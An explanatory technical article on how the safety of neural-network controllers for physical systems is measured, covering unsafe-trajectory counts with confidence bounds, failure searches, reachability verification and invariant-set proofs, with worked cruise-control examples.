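# Measuring the safety of verified learned controllers: unsafe trajectories, verification counts and runtime shields

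## State the safety claim before measuring it

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical system and gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. It takes the current state of the system, such as a car's position and speed, and outputs an action, such as how hard to brake. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units with many numerical settings that training adjusts. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, list aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among their uses. A wrong action in any of these can wreck the machine or injure somebody, so developers publish safety figures. These may be a count of simulated runs that ended badly, a count of what a verification program has proved, or the record of the controller with an emergency override. Each figure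 relates to a claim about certain starting conditions, a certain kind of accident and a certain length of time, and readers cannot interpret the figure without knowing that claim.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The program tries an action, a simulator computes what happens next, and the program receives a numerical reward. Over many runs, the training procedure adjusts the program's settings to favour actions that earn more reward. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this does not guarantee safety. During training the program has to try bad actions to learn their consequences, and after training it may still choose one. Developers can deduct reward for accidents, which discourages them but does not rule them out.

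### The closed loop

The controller and the physical system form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state that the controller reads next. The physical system moves continuously, while the controller runs at fixed intervals. It reads the state, picks an action, and holds that action constant until the next reading, which is called zero-order hold.

A small cruise control task shows all the parts. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, adapted it from Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. A car follows a lead car that drives at constant speed. Two numbers make up the state: the gap p between the cars, in metres, and their relative velocity v, in metres per second, which is negative while the gap is shrinking. The action is a relative acceleration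 a between −100 and 100 m/s², and positive values mean that the following car brakes. (Teuber and colleagues use the opposite sign.) With one reading every 0.1 seconds, the state at the next reading is

p′ = p + 0.1·v + 0.005·a

v′ = v + 0.1·a

A limit of 100 m/s² is about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far beyond what any road car can reach. The benchmark's numbers are therefore unrealistic for traffic, but the geometry is the same as for real braking.

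Kresse and colleagues trained their controllers for 200,000 steps, or about five and a half hours of simulated driving. The controllers received up to 10 points per step, from 10 for no acceleration down to 0 for maximum acceleration or braking. They lost 2,000 points for a collision and 800 for falling more than 200 m behind, which also ended the run. A collision therefore cancelled out the reward for 200 steps, or 20 seconds, of perfectly smooth driving.

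A trajectory is the sequence of states that the closed loop passes through from one starting state. In the cruise control task, the starting state determines the whole trajectory. But the definition that Akinwande and colleagues give allows for disturbances at every step. With disturbances, a single starting state has many possible trajectories, and a safety claim has to cover all of them.

### When braking comes too late

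Suppose the following car is closing at speed s, so that v = −s. Under full braking the closing speed drops by 100 m/s every second and reaches zero after s/100 seconds. The average closing speed over that time is s/2, so the car uses up s/2 × s/100 = s²/200 metres of the gap. It avoids a collision only if the gap is larger than that:

p > v²/(2·100)

If the gap is steady or growing, any positive gap is enough. No other sequence of actions improves on this boundary, because full braking keeps the closing speed as low as possible at every moment and so uses up the least gap. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, obtains the same law for a point mass with a maximum acceleration of 1, where the stopping distance is v²/2. Intuition is unreliable here because the distance grows with the square of the speed.

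Two cars are each 10 m behind the lead car. The first is closing at 40 m/s and needs more than 8 m to avoid a collision. Full braking brings its closing speed to zero in 0.4 seconds, with 2 m to spare. The second is closing at 50 m/s and needs more than 12.5 m, so it hits the lead car after 0.28 seconds of full braking, still closing at about 22 m/s. Neither car has collided at 10 m, but only the first can still avoid a collision.

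States like the second have several names. Kresse and colleagues call the set of all such states the losing set. In robotics they are known from *Inevitable collision states*, which defines them as the states from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does. Könighofer and colleagues use "dangerous" in a stricter sense, for states from which the surroundings could force an accident. The difference would matter here if the lead car were free to brake. Every following distance would then have to allow for the lead car's worst possible braking, and the losing set would grow.

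The action that causes an accident may come long before the accident. Suppose the following car starts 100 m back, closing at 140 m/s. Full braking would bring the closing speed to zero within 98 m and avoid a collision. Instead, the controller coasts for one step and then brakes as hard as it can for the rest of the run.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap needed (m) | Action until next reading |
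|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100 | 140 | 98 | none |
| 0.1 | 86 | 140 | 98 | full braking |
| 0.5 | 38 | 100 | 50 | full braking |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 | full braking |
| 1.1 | −4 | 40 | – | – |

Only the first action is bad, but the car stays 12 m short throughout the ten flawless actions that follow. A safeguard that checked for a collision only one step ahead would not intervene until the reading at 1.0 seconds, when no action could prevent the collision. Kresse and colleagues found the same effect when they repaired controllers for this task. With starting gaps of up to 100 m, their program had to search continuations at least eleven steps deep.

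The cruise control task is unusual because its losing set can be written in one line of algebra. LaValle writes that for most robots there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is in the losing set. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, the question of which states a system can reach is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

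### The parts of a claim

A safety claim is a statement that, for every starting state in the initial set, the trajectory stays out of the unsafe set up to the horizon. The initial set contains the starting states that the claim covers. The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter, and the horizon is the number of control steps that the claim covers. Changing any of these, or the definition of "trajectory", can change the measured safety of the same controller.

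The initial set can determine the result regardless of the controller. If a tester draws starting states for the cruise control task evenly from gaps up to 100 m and closing speeds up to 200 m/s, about 53% of them lie in the losing set, so even the best possible controller would crash in more than half of the runs. Kresse and colleagues excluded these states by building their initial set from rectangular boxes that lie wholly on the safe side of the boundary. The boxes cover about 96% of the safe states within the paper's limit on the gap. This choice is fair, but the omitted 4% presumably lies along the curved boundary, where a controller has the least room for error.

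In a spacecraft-docking task from the same paper, the choice of starting states changed which of two controllers looked safer. The paper tests one controller from an existing competition and three of the authors' own. Runs started either on a circle 130 m from the docking point or in the region for which they wanted a proof. The competition controller was safe in 95.2% of runs from the circle and 100% from the region. One of the new controllers was safe in 96.0% of runs from the circle and 75.9% from the region.

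The cruise control task defines the unsafe set as all states with p at or below 0, which count as collisions. By this definition, a controller is safe whether it comes within one centimetre of the lead car's bumper or drops half a kilometre behind. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, by contrast, count a car in a lane-following task as unsafe when it strays too far from the centre of the lane, turns too far from the lane's direction or exceeds a speed limit, with no obstacle involved. "Zero unsafe trajectories" therefore rules out different events in the two tasks. When obstacles move, the unsafe set also changes from step to step, and the definition in *Closing the Loop* allows for this.

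The horizon matters because accidents take time to develop. The trajectory in the table above counts as safe over ten steps and unsafe over eleven. Wu and colleagues report a more realistic case, in which a simulated drone must fly past obstacles under a controller trained with the published method RESPO. The drone stayed safe from 65.7% of sampled starting states over 15 steps, and from 21.3% over 500. For some applications, no finite horizon is long enough. Teuber and colleagues remark that the safety of a cruise control system must not depend on the length of the trip. A claim without a time limit needs a different kind of argument, usually one that finds an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside it.

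Whether a trajectory counts as safe can also depend on whether it includes the moments between readings. Suppose the gap is 0.1 m, the car is closing at 5 m/s, and the controller brakes fully. At the next reading the gap is again 0.1 m and the cars are separating at 5 m/s, so the readings show no collision. But halfway between the readings the gap was −0.025 m, which means the cars had collided. Kresse and colleagues require a positive gap at every instant, while a simulator that checks only the readings would pass this run.

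### Evidence, and the answers a verifier can give

Once the claim is fixed, three kinds of evidence can bear on it. A tester can simulate trajectories from sampled starting states and count the unsafe ones. The count describes the sampled states and, with statistics, can be used to estimate how common failures are. A verifier, a program that tries to prove the claim for every trajectory, can also cover starting states that nobody sampled. Finally, the developer can attach a shield, which checks each proposed action while the system runs and replaces it if it could lead to the unsafe set. The evidence then applies only to the controller and shield together. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, divides its methods similarly into failure analysis by sampling, reachability analysis and runtime monitoring.

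A verifier returns one of three answers: verified, violated or unknown. Soundness and completeness describe how far to trust those answers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls a verifier sound if every claim it reports as verified is true, and complete if it never answers unknown and never reports a violation that does not exist. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses "sound" in the same way but calls a verifier "complete" if it recognises every true claim as true. Under either definition, it is easy to achieve one property without the other. A program that always answers unknown is sound, because it never verifies a false claim, and a program that always answers verified is complete.

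A verifier used for safety must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false claim as verified. A missed proof wastes time and may keep a usable controller out of service, but a false proof puts a dangerous controller into service with a certificate. False proofs are also harder to catch, because a tool that reports a violation can supply the offending input for anyone to run, while a reported proof has no such simple check. The rules of the yearly competition for neural network verifiers reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the correct answer to a test problem is generally not known in advance, so when tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reports a violation, which must produce a valid counterexample.

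Most verifiers for closed loops give up completeness to keep soundness. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some it cannot. Kresse and colleagues certify a controller as safe up to a given horizon if this set does not overlap the unsafe set at any time up to that horizon. If the sets do overlap, the system may be able to reach an unsafe state, or the overlap may contain only unreachable states, so the controller's safety is unknown. One of their controllers, for a car steering between two obstacles, produced no unsafe trajectory in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the verifier found an overlap with the unsafe set at the third step. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the sampling missed a rare failure or the over-approximation included states the car never reaches.

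## Count unsafe trajectories in simulation

To count unsafe trajectories, a tester draws a starting state at random from the initial set and simulates the closed loop. At each control step, the controller receives the current state and returns an action, and the simulator computes the motion until the next step. The run ends when the trajectory enters the unsafe set, reaches the goal (if the task has one) or reaches the horizon. The tester repeats this with new starting states and reports the number of unsafe trajectories and the number of runs, counting each unsafe trajectory once regardless of how many of its states are unsafe.

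The check also has to cover the time between readings. In the cruise control task, the gap τ seconds after a reading is p + vτ + ½aτ². The gap is smallest either at one of the two readings or at τ = −v/a, if that falls between them, so checking these three moments is enough. For systems without such a formula, the tester can simulate in much smaller time steps than the controller uses, which makes missing a brief contact less likely but still possible.

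The count of unsafe trajectories describes one trained controller, not the procedure that trained it. Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise control controllers with the same settings but different random seeds. In 1,000 runs per controller, the share that ended in a collision ranged from 12.2% to 33.4%.

### What counts as a violation

Researchers use "safety violation" for several quantities, so a controller can look safe by one measure and dangerous by another. Suppose a controller is in the unsafe set at 0.1% of steps, and each trajectory lasts 500 steps. If steps were unsafe independently of each other, a trajectory would stay safe with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%, so about 39% of trajectories would be unsafe.

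Unsafe steps tend to cluster, because a car that has left its lane needs time to return. If 0.1% of steps are unsafe, a 500-step trajectory contains 0.5 unsafe steps on average. Then 50% of trajectories would be unsafe if each unsafe trajectory contained one unsafe step, but only 1% would be if each contained 50. Readers therefore cannot convert a rate per step into a rate per trajectory unless they know the average number of unsafe steps in an unsafe trajectory.

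Some researchers count violations during training, while the controller is still changing. This count matters when training takes place on a real machine, but it does not measure the finished controller's safety. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They called a training run fully safe if none of its 4,000 steps was unsafe. All 30 runs with a shield were fully safe, compared with 9 of 30 without one. This standard is strict, because even an independent 0.03% chance of an unsafe step would make about 70% of runs fail it. It also does not distinguish a run with one unsafe step from a run with a thousand.

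*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) records a violation only when a run exceeds a cost budget of 100. The simulators add to this cost whenever the robot breaks a safety constraint. One controller, for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, had no violations in 10,000 runs, but its average cost was about 30 per run. Since no run cost more than 100, at least 29% of the runs must have broken the constraint, and a count of unsafe trajectories would include all of them.

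A low count of unsafe trajectories can also come from a controller that barely functions. Another controller for the same robot exceeded the cost budget in 97.5% of runs. When GS and colleagues added noise to its sensor readings, scaled to 5% of each reading's range, it never exceeded the budget. But the robot failed at its task in 85.7% of those runs, and a run that ends early leaves little time to break a speed limit. They therefore count a run as a failure if the robot either exceeds the budget or does not complete its task. Testers who want to keep safety separate from performance can report the two rates separately.

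### Confidence bounds

A count of zero leaves room for failures that the sample happened to miss. If the true probability of an unsafe trajectory is p, then n independent runs are all safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the probability of an unsafe run is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing 1,000 clean runs would be less than one in twenty. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, so a bound of one in a million needs about 3 million clean runs. Small samples give much higher bounds, such as 9.5% for the 30 fully safe training runs of Hashimoto and colleagues.

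When k of n runs are unsafe, the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, extends the same reasoning in both directions. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer unsafe runs would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower end is the value at which k or more would have that probability. Both ends are quantiles of the beta distribution, which spreadsheets and statistics packages can compute:

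lower end = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper end = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

The safest of the five cruise control controllers had 122 collisions in 1,000 runs, which gives an interval of 10.2% to 14.4%. With one unsafe run in 1,000, the interval would be 0.003% to 0.56%, and with none it would be 0 to 0.37%. This last upper bound is higher than the 0.3% above because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on the upper side, so a report should state which bound it uses. The common textbook approximation, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless with zero failures because it gives an interval of zero width.

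These formulas require independent runs. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each run and draw a new starting state and new noise. A thousand segments cut from one long drive are not independent, because each segment starts where the previous one stopped. In a simulation without random disturbances, repeating a starting state adds no information because it always produces the same trajectory.

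The tester must also fix the controller before drawing the test states. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) explicitly requires, for its statistical bounds, that the test states be independent of both training and model selection. Suppose a developer trains 20 controllers, each with a true unsafe rate of 0.3%, and tests each one on its own 1,000 runs. Each controller has about a 5% chance of having no unsafe runs, so the chance that at least one of the 20 has none is about 64%. If the developer publishes only that one, the stated bound is wrong. Testing the chosen controller on another 1,000 runs with new starting states would make the bound valid again.

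Testing one controller under many conditions raises a similar problem, because each additional bound is another chance of error. GS and colleagues tested each controller under nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise and wanted 90% confidence in all nine bounds together, so they divided the permitted 10% error by nine (the Bonferroni correction). When none of 10,000 runs is unsafe, this raises the upper bound from about 0.023% to about 0.045%.

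### The starting distribution

Every such bound holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the starting states. Kresse and colleagues' docking task, Docking2D, shows how much this can matter. A 12 kg spacecraft has to approach a docking point, and its trajectory is unsafe if it ever exceeds a speed limit of 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre between it and that point.

The table compares the competition controller with the three new ones, starting from the 130 m circle and from the region intended for the proof, where both coordinates lie between 70 and 120 m. Kresse and colleagues trained the new controllers on starts from the circle and ran each controller 1,000 times from there. The last column gives the number of cells that a repair program changed before the verifier could certify the controller for the region. A cell is a small box of states within which a controller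 always takes the same action.

| Controller | Safe runs from the circle | Safe runs from the region | Cells changed before certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 95.2% | 100% | not certified |
| New, seed 1 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| New, seed 2 | 95.6% | 100% | 0 |
| New, seed 3 | 96.0% | 75.9% | 3,309 |

From the circle, the competition controller and the second and third new ones have nearly the same rate of unsafe runs. The third had 40 unsafe runs in 1,000, and the interval for its rate, 2.9% to 5.4%, includes the observed rates of the other two. From the region, the third controller is unsafe in almost a quarter of runs, while the other two have no unsafe runs. One likely reason is that the region includes some very fast starts. At its nearest corner, the speed limit is about 0.403 m/s and the craft may start at up to 0.396 m/s, which leaves the controller almost no room for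 error.

The verifier certified the second controller for the region without any changes, yet the controller exceeded the speed limit in 44 of 1,000 runs from the circle. The certificate still holds because all 44 runs started outside the region. Quoting it without the initial set would wrongly suggest that the controller is safe from every start in the circle.

The sampled distribution also includes the surroundings. GS and colleagues tested a simulated car that has to reach a goal without exceeding a cost budget. In the standard layouts, one controller exceeded the budget in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, with an upper bound of 20.5%. After layout changes that GS and colleagues class as mild, the same controller exceeded the budget in 90.9% of runs. The bound was correct for the standard layouts, but it could not be used to predict this increase.

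### A clean count without a proof

In Car2D, a task from Kresse and colleagues, a car steers between two obstacles. The car starts somewhere in a square with 1 m sides, at just under 1 m/s, and the controller adjusts its speed and steering once per second. None of the 1,000 simulated runs was unsafe, but the safety proof failed because the verifier's over-approximation overlapped the unsafe set at the third step. At its starting speed, the car is about level with the first obstacle by then.

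The repair program took 42 seconds to find changes that made the controller certifiable. It altered the steering in 39 cells and left the controller unchanged everywhere else. The sampled trajectories had almost never visited several of the altered regions.

The original controller may have had a rare failure, or the overlap may have been a false alarm. A clean record over 1,000 runs is compatible with up to 3 unsafe starts in every 1,000. The rarely visited cells do not settle the question, because samples would seldom land there in either case. A single simulated collision would show that the failure was real, whereas more clean runs would only lower the upper bound on the rate of unsafe starts.

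### Searching for failures

A tester can search for such a collision instead of sampling at random. This is usually called falsification, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) defines as showing that some starting state leads to a trajectory that breaks the specification. One example is enough, so the search does not have to cover the whole initial set. Falsification also needs fewer assumptions about the controller and the physical system than a proof does.

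Most searches for unsafe trajectories need a measure of how close a safe run came to failing, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles. An optimiser can then change the starting state or the disturbances to reduce that distance. Random sampling does not use this measure.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, compared random sampling with two searches on the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. The software picks its path by a hierarchy of rules and is not a learned controller, but the searches use only its inputs and outputs, so a tester could apply them to a learned controller too. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and at every step the simulator adds noise to that vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. The noise along the road has a standard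 deviation of 1 m at close range and 2 m at 50 m.

Random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. The 95% upper bound on the collision probability is therefore about 0.15% per run. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require 3 million collision-free runs, which would take about four and a half years at the same pace.

The first of the two searches was adaptive stress testing, which trains a second program by reinforcement learning to choose the noise. This adversary receives less reward for improbable noise. If a run ends without a collision, it also receives a penalty that grows with the distance the truck kept from the other vehicle. It therefore learns to cause collisions using noise that is as probable as possible. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a well-known early application,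 in which Lee and colleagues looked for the most likely mid-air collisions under a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft. After training for 1,000 runs with the truck, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs.

The other search, diffusion-based failure sampling, began with 500 random noise sequences. It kept the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle, trained a generative model to produce similar sequences, drew new ones from the model and repeated the process. This caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but its noise was far more probable and more varied than the adversary's. The adversary tended to repeat one pattern that worked.

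The search chose the noise in both cases, so neither 94.6% nor 3% estimates how often the truck would crash on the road. The results are also consistent with the 2,000 clean random runs, since the noise that causes a collision may be very rare. To estimate the true failure probability from a search, a tester has to weight each unsafe run by the probability of its noise under the original noise model, divided by its probability under the search, and then average the weights over all runs, counting safe runs as zero. The estimate is sound only if the search can produce every kind of noise that leads to a failure.

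Developers can also examine the failures that a search finds. Warner and colleagues calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each of the nine collisions. In four cases, the required braking exceeded 7 m/s², more than the truck can manage, so the truck was already in its losing set. They attribute the other five collisions to the driving software, because the truck could still have stopped.

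When real tests are expensive, a search for failures can use simulations to choose which ones to run. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents one such method, which corrects the simulator's predictions with a few results from the target system. Across driving, object-handling and four-legged walking tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling with the same testing budget.

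A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety, because the search may be poor. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) made it possible to measure how good a search is. The method finds the smallest sensor noise that can make a controller fail from a given starting state. It builds a tree of possible trajectories in which each branch is an action. At each branch, a neural network verifier calculates the least noise that would make the controller choose that action. The program always extends the branch that needs the least noise, so the first unsafe trajectory it completes has the smallest noise of any within the run length it considers, to within a small numerical tolerance.

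In a task where a cart balances a pole, the smallest noise that caused a failure was 1.6% of the sensor range. Krish and colleagues then ran three published attack methods on the same controller. The best first succeeded at 1.65%, but the other two needed 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester who relied on either of those two would have concluded that the controller tolerates eight to nine times as much noise as it does.

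The guarantee covers one starting state at a time. To find the most vulnerable starting state, Krish and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the next state to try. For an aircraft collision avoidance system, this took about 110 searches to come close to the smallest noise they knew of, 0.63% of the sensor range, while random sampling took more than 200. Bayesian optimisation did not reliably find the exact minimum, because the worst state lay where the required noise jumps from one state to the next.

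## Prove that no unsafe trajectory exists

Simulation cannot prove safety over infinitely many starting states because it checks them one at a time. Most closed-loop verifiers use forward reachability, which propagates whole sets of states through the loop one control step at a time. The alternative is to find a region that contains every initial state and no unsafe states, then prove that no single step of the closed loop leaves it.

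### Forward reachability

A forward reachability verifier works with boxes instead of single states. In the cruise control task, a box combines a range of gaps with a range of relative velocities. The verifier covers the initial set with boxes and takes each box through four steps:

1. It computes a range that contains every action the controller could choose anywhere in the box.
2. It combines the box, the actions and the equations of motion into a new box that contains every possible state at the next reading.
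3. It computes a larger box that also contains every state the system passes through before that reading.
4. It checks whether this larger box overlaps the unsafe set. If not, it starts again from the new box, until it reaches the horizon.

Suppose the gap p is between 50 and 51 m, the relative velocity v is between −20 and −19 m/s, and the controller brakes at 50 m/s² everywhere in this box. The smallest gap at the next reading belongs to the car that starts closest and closes fastest, and the largest gap to the car that starts farthest away and closes slowest:

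smallest p′ = 50 + 0.1·(−20) + 0.005·50 = 48.25

largest p′ = 51 + 0.1·(−19) + 0.005·50 = 49.35

Braking raises the relative velocity by 5 m/s, so v′ is between −15 and −14 m/s. All the cars are still closing at the next reading, so the gap shrinks throughout the step. The box for the motion between readings therefore has gaps from 48.25 to 51 m and relative velocities from −20 to −14 m/s. It contains no collision, and the verifier continues from the new box.

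This calculation assumes that the controller holds its action constant between readings. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) documents a yearly competition for closed-loop verifiers in which the tool immrax instead treated every controller as reacting continuously. The proofs from immrax therefore apply to a slightly different closed loop.

The new box may contain states where the controller takes different actions. Kresse and colleagues trained controllers that take a single action within each cell, which measures about 2.5 m by 5 m/s in the cruise control task. Their verifier cuts every new box along the cell boundaries, so each piece has one exact action and the first of the four steps needs no approximation. With an ordinary neural network, the action varies within the box, so the verifier has to bound it.

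The formal definition of "certified safe" follows the same procedure. Let X₀ be the boxes that cover the initial set and Xₖ the boxes after k steps. Let π(B) be the controller's action in box B, and Tube(B, π(B)) the box that encloses the motion from B until the next reading. Every state that the system can visit in H steps then lies in

Reach(H) = the union of Tube(B, π(B)) over all boxes B in X₀, X₁, …, X₍H−1₎

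The controller is certified safe to horizon H if Reach(H) does not overlap the unsafe set.

### From a finite horizon to all time

A proof for H steps does not cover step H + 1. But a verifier can sometimes extend it to all time with a fixed-point test, which checks whether the newest set of boxes lies inside the previous one:

Xₖ₊₁ ⊆ Xₖ, and Reach(k + 1) does not overlap the unsafe set

If this holds, every state in Xₖ leads back into Xₖ, so Xₖ is an invariant set. The verifier has already checked the motion from every state in Xₖ, so its check also covers all later steps.

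A very simple controller shows how this works. Suppose it follows the rule a = −10v, so that it brakes in proportion to the closing speed. The gap starts between 5 and 6 m and the relative velocity between −1 and 1 m/s. After one step,

v′ = v + 0.1·(−10v) = 0

p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005·(−10v) = p + 0.05v

Every car now matches the lead car's speed, with a gap between 4.95 and 6.05 m. The second step changes nothing (X₂ = X₁), so the test succeeds, which proves safety for a drive of any length.

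The verifier needs more steps to reach a fixed point for realistic controllers. After Kresse and colleagues repaired their five cruise control controllers, it reached one for each within its limit of 200 steps. If a task has a goal, the verifier can instead follow the boxes until they all reach it. This took more than 850 steps for the docking spacecraft, and the proof does not cover what the spacecraft does after docking.

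### False alarms

A cruder verifier that keeps only the range of each quantity would fail to prove that even the rule a = −10v is safe. Relative velocities from −1 to 1 m/s give actions from −10 to 10 m/s², but the verifier does not record that the cars that are closing are the ones that brake. It must therefore include the case of a car that is closing at 1 m/s and speeds up at 10 m/s², so the computed range of velocities doubles while the true range shrinks to zero.

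| Step | True velocities (m/s) | Computed velocities (m/s) | True smallest gap (m) | Computed smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 to 2 | 4.95 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 to 4 | 4.95 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 0 | −8 to 8 | 4.95 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 0 | −16 to 16 | 4.95 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 0 | −26 to 26 | 4.95 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0 | −36 to 36 | 4.95 | −2.45 |

By the sixth step the computed box includes collisions, although no real car ever comes closer than 4.95 m. (The growth slows after the fourth step only because the task limits actions to 100 m/s² in either direction.)

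The shape of the boxes adds further impossible states. In the earlier example, a car can have the smallest gap of 48.25 m only if it started out closing at 20 m/s, so it must now be closing at 15 m/s. But the box also includes a car at 48.25 m closing at 14 m/s. The reachable states form a slanted parallelogram that fills about 91% of the box. The next step starts from the whole box, including the impossible states.

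Merging boxes can also cause false alarms. Cutting boxes along cell boundaries keeps increasing their number, so Kresse and colleagues' verifier replaces all the boxes in a cell with one box that contains them. Suppose one box has gaps from 48.25 to 48.5 m and velocities from −15 to −14.8 m/s, and another has gaps from 49.1 to 49.35 m and velocities from −14.2 to −14 m/s. The merged box has eleven times their combined area. If a merged box fails the safety check, the verifier goes back one step and recomputes the boxes that led to it, this time without merging them. If the recomputed boxes pass, merging caused the alarm, and the verifier stops merging in that cell at that step.

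Sasaki and colleagues report what is probably a false alarm of this general kind for the competition's docking controller. The simulated trajectories looked stable over the required 40 seconds, but the set computed by the verifier CORA "explodes over time", and the result was unknown after 95 seconds of computing.

A failed proof by itself therefore never shows that a controller is unsafe. Better software can remove many false alarms, but not all of them, because reachability is undecidable in general. A simulated unsafe trajectory can also be a false alarm, because numerical errors in the simulator could push a safe trajectory over the boundary. CORA first simulates random runs. If one is unsafe, it recomputes that run with guaranteed enclosures before it reports a violation.

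### Tighter enclosures

The blow-up in the table disappears if the verifier stores how the action depends on the state. For the rule a = −10v, it could store the equation itself. A neural network is not linear, but the verifier can bound the network's output between two linear functions of the input, which approximately preserves the relation between state and action.

The enclosure starts with bounds on the network's individual units. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x) for input x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the output is at least 0 and at most (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, for example, these bounds allow any output from 0 to 0.5, although the true output is 0. A method called CROWN combines such bounds across all layers into one pair of linear functions that bound the network's output. For the physical motion, many verifiers use Taylor models, which consist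 of a polynomial and an interval that covers the remaining error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) connects the two methods so that the linear relation passes from the network to the motion without being reduced to a box.

Verifiers also split boxes into smaller ones. If a verifier splits the range of x at zero, the ReLU is linear on each half and the bounds are exact. Splitting also helps the crude verifier in the table. If it splits the velocities into pieces 0.2 m/s wide, the computed range after one step is −0.2 to 0.2 m/s instead of −2 to 2, and it stays there. But the computed smallest gap still falls by 0.02 m at each step, so the false alarm occurs at step 248 instead of step 6. Using the linear relation removes the false alarm.

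Shen and Chou found that dividing the starting set into eight parts reduced the volume of the computed set from 91.94 to 27.56. The running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds because a graphics processor handled the parts in parallel. Long horizons remained difficult. For a drone with a neural network controller, the volume of the computed set was a median of 1.9 times that of a box around sampled trajectories over the basic horizon, and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude the 42% of cases in which the computed set did not stay finite. Splitting the drone's roll, pitch and yaw angles lowered the ratio for the long horizon to 6.2 and the share of excluded cases to 24%.

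Splitting produces more boxes when there are more state variables. Halving a box along both variables of the cruise control task gives 4 boxes, but halving one along all 12 variables of a drone gives 4,096, so verifiers have to choose where to cut. Wu and colleagues start with the variables in the safety requirement, such as the drone's position and angle, and then cut where changing the box's size would most reduce its overlap with the unsafe set.

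Another way to limit the growth is to work backwards from the unsafe set. The verifier computes all states from which the system could enter the unsafe set within a given number of steps, and the controller is safe for that horizon if none of them is in the initial set. A state must be included if any disturbance could lead from it to the unsafe set, even if most would not. Running a neural network in reverse is hard because many inputs can produce the same action. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) introduced new methods for the backward calculation and combined them with forward reachability. The combination improved on existing reachability analysis.

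### Invariant sets and control envelopes

A verifier can prove safety without following trajectories if it is given an invariant set. The set must contain the initial set and no unsafe states. From any state in the set, the closed loop must end the next step inside the set and avoid the unsafe set throughout that step. The first step then ends inside the set, so the second starts there, and the same argument applies to every later step.

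For cruise control, the states from which full braking still avoids a collision form such a set. Full braking keeps the car in this set, but other actions often do too. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 50 m/s, the controller may coast for one step, because the gap falls to 15 m and full braking brings the closing speed to zero within 12.5 m. At a gap of 16 m, coasting would leave only 11 m, so the controller has to brake at about 28 m/s² or more.

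A rule that lists the allowed actions for each state is called a control envelope. It does not choose between them, which leaves the learned controller free to pursue comfort or fuel economy. Teuber and colleagues use envelopes to prove safety in three stages:

1. An engineer proves with a theorem prover that any controller obeying the envelope is safe for all time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that interact with continuous motion. It covers the time between readings and works even if the equations of motion have no exact solution formula.
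2. A program converts the envelope into a formula that says which actions are allowed in which states.
3. A neural network verifier searches the invariant set for a state in which the learned controller would choose a forbidden action. If it proves that there is none, the safety proof for the envelope carries over to the controller.

The third stage analyzes the network only once, however long the system will run. Formulas for stopping distance contain v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' program therefore encloses each curve between straight line segments, passes the resulting linear conditions to an existing verifier, and checks any counterexample against the original curve. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is exactly linear in the region around each counterexample. For the cruise control task, the program took between 47 and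 300 seconds either to prove safety or to list every region of counterexamples.

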